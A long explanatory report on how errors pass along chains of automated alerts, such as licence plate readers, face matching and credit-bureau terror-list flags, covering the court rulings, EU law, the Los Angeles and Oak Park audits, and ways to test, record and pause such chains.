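Both views depend on the judge knowing that police used software. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes police reports in which officers "identified the suspect vehicle" after reviewing footage, with no mention of the algorithm that found it. The defence then sees only the evidence that police collected afterwards and can't challenge the step that led to it. A warrant form with a required field for the source of the identification would make this omission harder.

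### Officers who relied on someone else's mistake

Courts have been more forgiving when the mistake was in another agency's record. In July 2004 an investigator in Coffee County, Alabama, asked a clerk whether there were any warrants for Bennie Dean Herring. The clerk phoned neighbouring Dale County, whose computer showed an active one. Officers stopped Herring, arrested him and found drugs and a pistol. Within about 15 minutes Dale County called back to say the warrant was no longer valid. A court had recalled it five months earlier, but nobody had updated the database.

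In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that prosecutors could use the drugs and gun as evidence. The majority reasoned that excluding evidence is meant to deter police misconduct and would do little to deter an isolated, careless mistake by another county's staff. It said the result could differ if police had been reckless in maintaining the records, or if such errors were routine. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that the risk of losing evidence would give police a reason to keep their databases accurate.

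*Herring* decided what evidence a criminal court may hear, but *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014) was about whether an innocent person can claim compensation. One night in 2009, a police camera misread a 3 as a 7 on the plate of Denise Green's burgundy Lexus and matched it to a stolen grey GMC truck. The officers in the camera car had a prisoner with them, so they radioed the alert for someone else to handle. Dispatch confirmed that the misread number belonged to a stolen truck.

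Sergeant Ja Han Kim heard the radio traffic and drove behind Green. He had a chance to read her plate but didn't check the whole number. Several officers then pointed guns at her, and she was on her knees in handcuffs before anyone noticed the error. Kim said he had assumed that the first officers had verified the plate. A lower court ruled for the police without a trial, but the appeals court reversed. It held that a jury could find Kim's assumption unreasonable because nobody had told him they had checked the plate.

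In a more recent ruling, from August 2025, Judge Judith Levy instead dismissed Porcha Woodruff's claim over her arrest in Detroit, according to SAN's *Judge dismisses claim after facial recognition led to wrongful arrest*. She found that the arresting officer had been unaware of the flawed facial recognition. The ACLU had argued in a brief, described in its *Woodruff v. Oliver*, that the faulty face match had tainted the investigation and that police didn't have probable cause.

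These cases differ partly because of what the officer knew. Kilmer ran the search himself, so he can't claim not to know where the name came from. The officer in Woodruff's case had a better defence because she knew less. This creates a bad incentive, because if each hand-off leaves out the doubts about an alert and where it came from, the next person has an excuse. Under *Green*, it matters whether an officer should have checked, which reduces that incentive.

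When responsibility is divided, a victim can be left with nobody to sue successfully. An American city isn't liable just because it employs an officer who violates someone's rights. The victim has to show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. A written rule that a match is only a lead can therefore help the city in court, even if officers ignore it. The victim then has to prove poor training or a habit of ignoring the rule to hold the city liable. Qualified immunity can also protect the officer.

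The problem also arises when the alert comes from a private company. The ACLU (2026) wrote that a Maryland detective sought Kimberlee Williams's arrest on "the thinnest of leads" from a corporate investigator. The investigator couldn't arrest anyone, and the detective hadn't run the search behind the lead.

Legislation could settle some of this in advance. In October 2026, New Jersey lawmakers took up a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants (Migueis, 2026, *License Plate Tracking and Police AI*). By 11 November a committee had advanced the bill, according to ID Tech, but it wasn't yet law. Its terms may change, since sponsors told Janoski (2026, *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*) that they wanted to understand how police use the technology before deciding on restrictions.

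### False terrorist alerts at a credit bureau

Private companies also use a version of the "only a lead" defence. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in California. The dealer ordered a credit report from TransUnion, one of the three big American credit bureaus. The report carried an alert that his name matched one on a Treasury Department list of people, including terrorists and drug traffickers, who are barred from doing business in the United States. The dealer refused to sell him the car, and his wife bought it instead.

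TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names, though birth dates or middle names could have ruled out many of the false matches. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had such alerts in their files. A jury awarded more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million.

TransUnion argued that its alert had only called people a "potential match". In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected this argument, reasoning that calling someone a potential terrorist does much the same kind of harm as calling them a terrorist. But it also ruled, five to four, that only 1,853 of the 8,185 people could sue in federal court over the inaccurate alerts, namely those whose reports TransUnion had sent to a business during the period in question. The false alerts about the other 6,332 had stayed in their files, and the majority held that these alerts had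 caused them no concrete harm.

Only people whose alerts had been handed off therefore had a claim. This makes sense if harm starts only when somebody else sees the alert. The dissenting justices objected that the law had given all 8,185 people a right to accurate files. The ruling also gives a bureau less reason to correct errors before it sends them, when correcting them would help most.

### Notice, dispute and correction

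American credit reporting still has one of the most complete divisions of duties of any alert chain. The Fair Credit Reporting Act assigns separate duties to the business that uses a report, the bureau that supplies it and the company that provided the information in it (the furnisher).

| Who | What the law requires | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau | Follow reasonable procedures to ensure the greatest possible accuracy | Whenever it prepares a report |
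| Lender that refuses credit because of a report | Tell the applicant, name the bureau, and explain how to get a free copy and dispute errors | The applicant has 60 days to request the free copy |
| Bureau | Investigate a dispute, and correct or delete anything it can't verify | Usually 30 days, sometimes 45 |
| Furnisher | Investigate a dispute that the bureau passes on, and send corrections to the other national bureaus it informed | The same period |
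| Bureau | On request, tell recent recipients about a deletion | Covers reports from the past six months, or two years for employers |

The lender's notice is the part most useful to other chains of automated systems. Someone who learns only that an application failed can't know that a false alert caused it, just as a suspect can't challenge a face match that police never mention. A bureau must remove a disputed entry it can't verify, so the consumer doesn't have to prove the entry is wrong.

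The last duty is the weakest because a bureau must tell earlier recipients about a deletion only if the consumer asks and names them. A person who doesn't know who received a false alert therefore can't fully use this protection. A log of recipients would solve this problem.

The Act also lets a person recover actual losses from a negligent bureau. If the violation was wilful, the person can recover between $100 and $1,000 without proving the amount lost, and punitive damages are also possible. This matters because the harm from a short delay or an embarrassing refusal is hard to measure in money.

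### When a score counts as the decision

The lender must state in its notice that the bureau didn't make the decision. European law can treat the same situation the opposite way. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. After a lender refused a loan to someone identified only as OQ, OQ asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA gave a general description but withheld the details as trade secrets, and said that its customers made the decisions.

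The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, generally gives people a right not to face significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in this case, C-634/21, that producing the score is itself such a decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

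The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't, because it didn't know how the bureau had calculated it. Treating the score as a decision puts the duty on the party that has the information. Automated decisions are still lawful if they are necessary for a contract, if a law permits them or if the person explicitly consents, but they must come with safeguards. In the contract and consent cases, these include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result.

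The same reasoning could cover a fraud score if banks nearly always close the account in response. The meaning of "draws strongly" is less clear when a score is one of several factors. An operator can test how strongly the receiver relies on a score by counting how often the receiver departs from it. If a reviewer reads every case but follows the score 99 times in 100, the supplier should plan as though its score were the decision. Police use of personal data falls under a separate EU directive, so the judgment doesn't directly settle what happens after a face match.

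### The two-person rule in the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation using a remote biometric identification system (one that identifies people at a distance, typically by their faces) may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. They must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed the Act's requirements for such high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

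Two reviewers who look at the same pictures are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If each of them accepts 30% of false matches and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, both will accept about 14%, compared with 9% if their errors were unrelated. The rule would probably protect people better if one reviewer had to check something else, such as where the person was at the time.

EU or national lawmakers can also exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate. Mistakes by these authorities can lead to an arrest or a deportation. Other parts of the Act forbid law enforcement from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output, but in practice one reviewer's agreement can be enough to meet this rule.

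### What the new product liability rules would cover

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. They have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product.

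Several of its rules suit chains well. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. A manufacturer can't exclude its liability to the victim by contract. It also can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that someone else's act contributed, though it may be able to recover a share from that party afterwards. A supplier whose defective software contributed to an injury therefore couldn't escape liability just by pointing out that an officer should have checked the alert.

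But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of personal property or data. If the Toledo stop had happened in an EU country, Brandon Upchurch might have claimed for injuries from the police dog. A night in jail, a suspended benefit or a website's lost sales wouldn't qualify on its own.

The directive also doesn't treat information as a product, so it probably wouldn't cover an incorrect entry on a hot list. A supplier might argue that its software worked properly on bad data. The victim would then need to show that the software itself was defective, for example because it failed to mark a partial match as partial.

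### What was missing from the Los Angeles contracts

Organisations in a chain can use contracts to fill some of the gaps the law leaves. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General looked for such terms between the city's police and their three suppliers of plate readers. About 1,500 patrol cars have cameras from Axon, but Axon's storage system can't search by plate number, so officers search its data through Flock's application. The department had no written agreement with either company on how to protect Axon's data inside Flock's system. Without such an agreement, the inspector general couldn't establish how much access Flock had.

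In January 2025 Flock also lent the department 50 cameras for the Pacific Palisades after the wildfire there. The agreement made the city responsible for all acts and omissions concerning the captured data, and had no terms covering data breaches or other liability caused by Flock. The agreement was for six months, but the department was still using the cameras in July 2026. The city attorney's signature line was blank.

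The loan was free, which may be why it received less scrutiny than a purchase. The inspector general recommended that the department have a formal contract with every supplier and that the police commission approve each one, even when no money changes hands. Stronger terms are possible, since Motorola's contract lets the department audit the company's data security once a year. California's state auditor had already told the department in 2020 to add safeguards to its contracts.

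The LAPD let its main agreement with Flock expire on 11 July 2026 and stopped using 138 cameras, according to Biometric Update's *LAPD’s withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight*. The department wants enforceable terms on privacy, data ownership, security and outside access before it resumes. Flock calls this a pause and hopes to restore the partnership.

Those terms would protect people's data, but they wouldn't determine who pays when a wrong alert leads to a stop. The inspector general's recommended list covers security, privacy, access, retention and auditing. It doesn't include a minimum precision for alerts or a deadline for passing on a cancellation.

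A written duty also needs a particular person to carry it out. When Dayton, Ohio, approved its plate readers in 2022, its rules required police to get authorisation before sharing data with outsiders. Biometric Update reports that a police commander turned on automatic sharing without setting up the approval procedure. The problem surfaced only in October 2025, after a new officer took over the division and noticed how many outside agencies had access.

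### Assigning the duties

A contract can divide the cost of mistakes in a way that removes the reason to prevent them. Suppose a better warning label on partial matches would cost the supplier $30,000 a year and prevent $60,000 of harm. If three parties always split the cost of mistakes equally, the label saves the supplier only $20,000, so it has no financial reason to add it. If only the parties that broke a duty pay, and the other two met theirs, the supplier would pay the full $60,000 for leaving the label off, so it would add it.

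The injured person shouldn't have to wait while the parties argue about how much each owes. The organisation that acted is the easiest to identify, so it should pay first and then recover the money from whoever failed. If the Plymouth stop had cost Joel Feder $9,000 and all three parties had broken their duties, Plymouth would pay him $9,000 and recover $3,000 from each of the other two.

The table proposes a way to apply this to the Plymouth chain and does not describe existing contracts. Flock could accept its duties in its contract with each police force. A Minnesota police department can't easily impose terms on a sheriff in California, so the duties of the agency that lists a plate would have to come from the rules of the national database.

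| Duty | Who holds it | What the holder must do | Proof that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the entry | Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department (the listing agency, according to The Drive) | Enter every character of the plate, and record whether it is lost or stolen | A second employee's comparison with the original report |
| Accuracy of the match | Flock | Mark partial matches as partial, and report precision to each police force | A monthly count of right and wrong alerts |
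| Verification | Plymouth Police Department, through the officer leading the stop | Read the number from the photograph, look it up, and confirm the entry with the listing agency before a planned stop | The number searched, the time and the agency's answer |
| Withdrawal of the entry | Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department | Suspend a disputed entry at once, then correct or cancel it | The times of the complaint and the correction |
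| Delivery of the withdrawal | Flock | Send the change to every force that received the alert, and phone those that don't acknowledge it | A list of recipients and acknowledgements |
| Records | Plymouth Police Department | Keep the alert, the check and the reason for the stop together, and give the driver a copy on request | One file under the alert's number |
| Compensation | Plymouth Police Department first, then whichever parties broke a duty | Pay the driver within 60 days, then divide the cost among those parties | The payment, and a written finding on each duty |

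## Testing a chain and measuring its results

A chain can fail even when every duty in it has an owner. The operator can find some faults before launch, without risk to anyone, but needs good records to find the rest.

### Running the chain without acting

In a silent run, the upstream system sends real alerts, and the downstream system records the action it would have taken without taking it. Staff then check each alert against sources outside the chain. For a license plate alert, they read the number from the photograph and ask the listing agency whether it still wants the car. This measures the alerts' precision where the chain will run, which a supplier's own trials can't do.

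Missed cases are harder to count because they produce no alert. On a road where one plate in 10,000 is listed, a random sample of 1,000 passing cars would probably contain no listed car. The operator can more easily put the plates of 20 of its own vehicles on a test list, drive the vehicles past the cameras and count the alerts.

HMRC's Child Benefit pilot stopped families' payments, so it wasn't a silent run. HMRC could have made the same enquiries while it kept paying. After the pilot, it changed the process before the full rollout. A test covers only the version tested, so a chain needs another silent run after a change to any link.

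### The rule of three

Suppose staff check 300 cases from a silent run and find none that would have led to a wrong action. The true rate of wrong actions could still be about 1%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing none in 300 cases. In general, if n cases produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

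| Cases checked, none wrong | The true rate could still be about | Wrong actions per 10,000 alerts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

One wrong action in 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%.

The cases have to be independent and similar to those the chain will handle later. Three hundred alerts about the same parked car count as one case. The rule also applies to each group separately, so if only 30 of the 300 cases came from one district, the error rate there could still be 10%.

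The rule is also useful after launch. Police in Roseville, California, say that none of their 1,011 misread plates led to a stop or an arrest. That record is good, but it is consistent with a wrongful-stop rate of up to 0.3%, or about one for every 340 misreads.

### Test alerts and test cancellations

A silent run ends before the last hand-offs, so the operator also needs to send test alerts through the whole chain, including some that are deliberately faulty. Each test in the table repeats a failure from an earlier case.

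| Test | What should happen | Where it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| List a plate with two characters missing | The alert arrives marked as a partial match | Plymouth |
| Cancel an alert after two minutes, when someone has already forwarded a screenshot of it | Everyone learns of the cancellation, including whoever has the screenshot | Kenwood High School |
| Reply to a notice | The reply arrives and stops the deadline | Itch.io |
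| Make a checking system return invalid data | The receiver treats this as a failed check | AWS's support site |
| Send ten times the usual number of alerts | Automatic action slows down or stops | AWS's load balancers |

The tests should run in the evening as well as during office hours. At Kenwood, the alert reached patrol officers by an after-hours route that a test at noon might have missed. Before any test of a gun alert, everyone who could respond with force must know that it is a test.

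### What the Los Angeles audit counted

Once a chain is live, measurements of its results are only as reliable as its records. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General tried to determine the outcomes of the city's license plate alerts in August and September 2025.

| What the audit counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Plate reads by the department's cameras | 210,568,103 |
| Alerts from in-car readers | 50,180 (or 50,183, elsewhere in the audit) |
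| Different plates among those alerts | 5,911 |
| Correct plate matches with "no action taken" | 4,575 |
| Correct plate matches with the wrong action on record | 1,182 |
| Correct plate matches on cars that weren't stolen | 161 |
| Stolen cars recovered | 337 |
| Stolen plates found on cars not reported stolen | 24 |
| Arrests | 74, from 68 stops |
| Pursuits | 9 |

The readers helped police recover between five and six stolen cars a day, and all nine pursuits ended with the suspects surrendering or in custody. Officers used high-risk tactics in 46 of the 68 stops that led to arrests, so it is important to know how often such stops begin with an outdated entry, but this can't be determined from the audit.

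### How the records failed

The in-car software, made by Axon, lets an officer choose an outcome from a list. If the officer chooses nothing, it records "no action taken". The 4,575 therefore include both cases where an officer decided not to act and cases where an officer acted but never chose an outcome.

An officer can choose only one outcome per alert, although a single stop might involve an arrest, a recovered car and a citation. When several patrol cars drive to the same scene, each car's camera reads the plate and raises its own alert, which is partly why there were more than eight alerts for every plate. Each crew can then record a different outcome. The inspector general found 1,182 alerts where the recorded action didn't match what had happened.

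About 140 cars also have a second reader on the roof, from Motorola, and that system doesn't record outcomes at all.

The categories don't add up either. The "no action" alerts, the wrongly recorded ones, the 161 and the 337 total 6,255, which is 344 more than the number of plates, probably because some figures count alerts and others count plates. Officers chose an arrest label 85 times for what turned out to be 68 stops. The inspector general could correct this only by watching body-camera footage and reading the reports, so the arrest figures are the most reliable in the audit. The inspector general warns that the other figures can't be considered complete or accurate.

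### Why "one in three" isn't an error rate

The error rate people often quote from these results, one alert in three, is based on two outcomes that officers happened to record and leaves out nearly everything else. It is calculated as 161/(161 + 337), or 32%.

Most of the alerts it leaves out are the 4,575 with no recorded action. Officers had confirmed that these plates matched the list, but the records don't show whether the cars were still stolen. The share of the 5,911 plates with outdated entries could therefore be almost anywhere from about 3%, if all of those cars were still stolen, to about 80%, if none were. The audit also gives no count of misread plates, so nobody can calculate the alerts' overall precision from it.

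Dividing the 161 by 210 million reads would be just as misleading in the other direction, because nearly all of those reads were of cars nobody was looking for.

Press reports added errors. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reports that police pulled over 161 innocent people, but the audit doesn't give the number of stops, and some officers may have cleared a car by looking up its record instead of stopping it. The Record's *LAPD sidelines relationship with license-plate reader company Flock Safety* attributes the 161 cases to Flock, although the outcome data came from Axon's readers.

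### The department's response and the end of the Flock agreement

According to 404 Media, the department replied that such alerts mostly come from "the timing of record updates outside of the Department's control", for example when another police force or an owner is slow to clear a plate. That is plausible, since Los Angeles police can't delete other agencies' entries. But the department enters plates too, and the audit doesn't break down the 161 by who had listed the plates. Recording the source of each entry would have made it possible to test the department's explanation.

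The audit appeared on 10 July 2026, and the next day the department announced that it had stopped using Flock over concerns about privacy and control of the data. The inspector general and Rogelberg (2026), in *LAPD was one of Flock Safety’s biggest government customers*, both say the agreement expired in June, but Biometric Update gives the date as 11 July. Flock called the decision a surprise and blamed "misconceptions".

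Ending the agreement did not address the 161, because the in-car readers stayed. In September the police commission approved a ten-year, $235 million contract with Axon that includes more than 1,600 in-car readers, according to *LA Council to Review New Police License Plate Camera Contracts* (2026). The commission also approved a three-month trial of Axon cameras on streetlights. The city council voted 9–6 to veto the trial, one vote short of the ten it needed, so the trial can go ahead (Rainey, 2026, *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*).

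The inspector general had recommended a standard way to document every stop that starts with an alert. Without one, a repeat of the audit would cover more cameras but run into the same gaps in the records.

### Oak Park's count

Oak Park, a suburb of Chicago, had eight Flock cameras and much better records. Each month, its police reported to a citizens' oversight committee every stop that began with an alert. Johnson, the police chief, confirmed this practice in *Usage of Automatic License Plate Readers (ALPR)* (2025).

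In May 2024 the committee voted 4–3 against keeping the cameras, and both sides published their reasons. For the majority, *May 2024 Flock Analysis* (Barnhart, 2024) counted 37 stops in 21 months, from more than 5 million scanned plates. Of these stops, 32 were for cars reported stolen, and in 15 of the 32 (47%) the state's database was out of date. This error rate applies only to stops over stolen cars, and with so few stops, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 64%.

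The Oak Park Citizens Police Oversight Committee's *Memo of Dissent to CPOC Flock Vote* (2024) called the problem "statistically tiny" because police had released 12 people over outdated records in the first ten months, out of about 3 million scans. That figure describes the risk to a driver who passes a camera, which is very small. The majority's figure can also be right, because it describes how often an officer who stops a supposedly stolen car has the wrong person. It is the relevant figure for deciding whether to approach with a drawn gun.

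They also disagreed about race. Every driver stopped because of an outdated record was Black, except one whose race wasn't reported. The minority answered that the cameras don't record race and that the drivers' plates had been on the list. That explains why each alert went out, but outdated entries can still affect one group more than others, and only a count by group will show whether they do.

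Even in Oak Park, the minority pointed out, nobody knew how many alerts the police had received in those first ten months. Barnhart cites a police presentation that listed 140 alerts for stolen cars in April 2024, a month with no stops. The minority proposed reporting the alerts sent, the alerts police acted on, the ones they didn't and why, and the result of each stop, which would have supplied most of the missing information.

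The village board renewed the contract that June anyway, then ended it on 5 August 2025, according to the Village of Oak Park's *Automated License Plate Readers*. By then the debate had shifted to immigration searches by outside agencies.

### What to record

| Field | What to write down | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | One number for the whole incident, shared by every car and camera involved | One stop becomes several |
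| Alert | Its own number, the system that raised it, who made the source entry and when | Nobody can tell whose entries are out of date |
| Evidence seen | What the person looked at before acting, and the time | "Verified" may mean a second look at the same entry |
| Action | Every action taken, with a blank kept separate from "none" | An unfinished form looks like a decision |
| Outcome | What turned out to be true and how staff know, with "unknown" allowed | Only the dramatic outcomes get counted |
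| Time to withdrawal | When someone found the error, and when the last recipient confirmed the correction | A false alert stays active unnoticed |

Following up every alert that led to no action would take too long, but a random sample is enough. If Los Angeles had picked 200 of its 4,575 such alerts at random and asked the listing agencies about them, it could have estimated the share of all 4,575 that came from outdated entries to within about seven percentage points.

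### When to pause the connection

The operator should choose the stopping rules before launch and name someone who can apply them without asking permission. Pausing can mean going back to a silent run, so that alerts still arrive and staff can study the fault. These results justify a pause:

- a single arrest, armed stop or other irreversible action that skipped a required check
- any action on an alert after its cancellation
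- precision below the level that the action requires, overall or for one group
- more alerts than the reviewers can check in the time set for each
- unknown outcomes for more than, say, a tenth of the actions

A rule for pausing a chain when precision falls should allow for chance variation between batches. Suppose an action requires 90% precision and staff check alerts in batches of 50. If precision is exactly 90%, a batch will contain five wrong alerts on average, and a rule to pause at ten or more would stop the chain only about once in 40 batches. If precision had dropped to 75%, the same rule would pause the chain after the first batch about 84% of the time.

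Cases that close quickly can distort the result, as they did in HMRC's early Child Benefit figures. It's better to follow everyone whose case opened in the same week until nearly all those cases have closed.

### What incident databases can show

Public collections of incidents are useful for planning tests because they show that a type of failure is possible and often how it happened. One well-documented case is enough reason to test for that failure. The collections can't show how common it is, because they leave out alerts that were handled correctly and most of the ones that weren't.

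In Oak Park, the committee had received no complaints about any of the 15 mistaken stops, and without the monthly reports hardly anyone would have known about them. The Institute for Justice found only 27 wrongful stops nationwide in about eight years. The two counts use different methods, but since one suburb had 15 in 21 months, the national list probably contains only a small fraction of the cases.

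The number of entries in a database may also rise only because reporters have become interested, and two databases that list the same case may both have taken it from one news story. An entry can present a guess as a fact, as the OECD's entry on itch.io did. Anyone who uses an entry to design a test should check the police report, the court filing or the company's own account.
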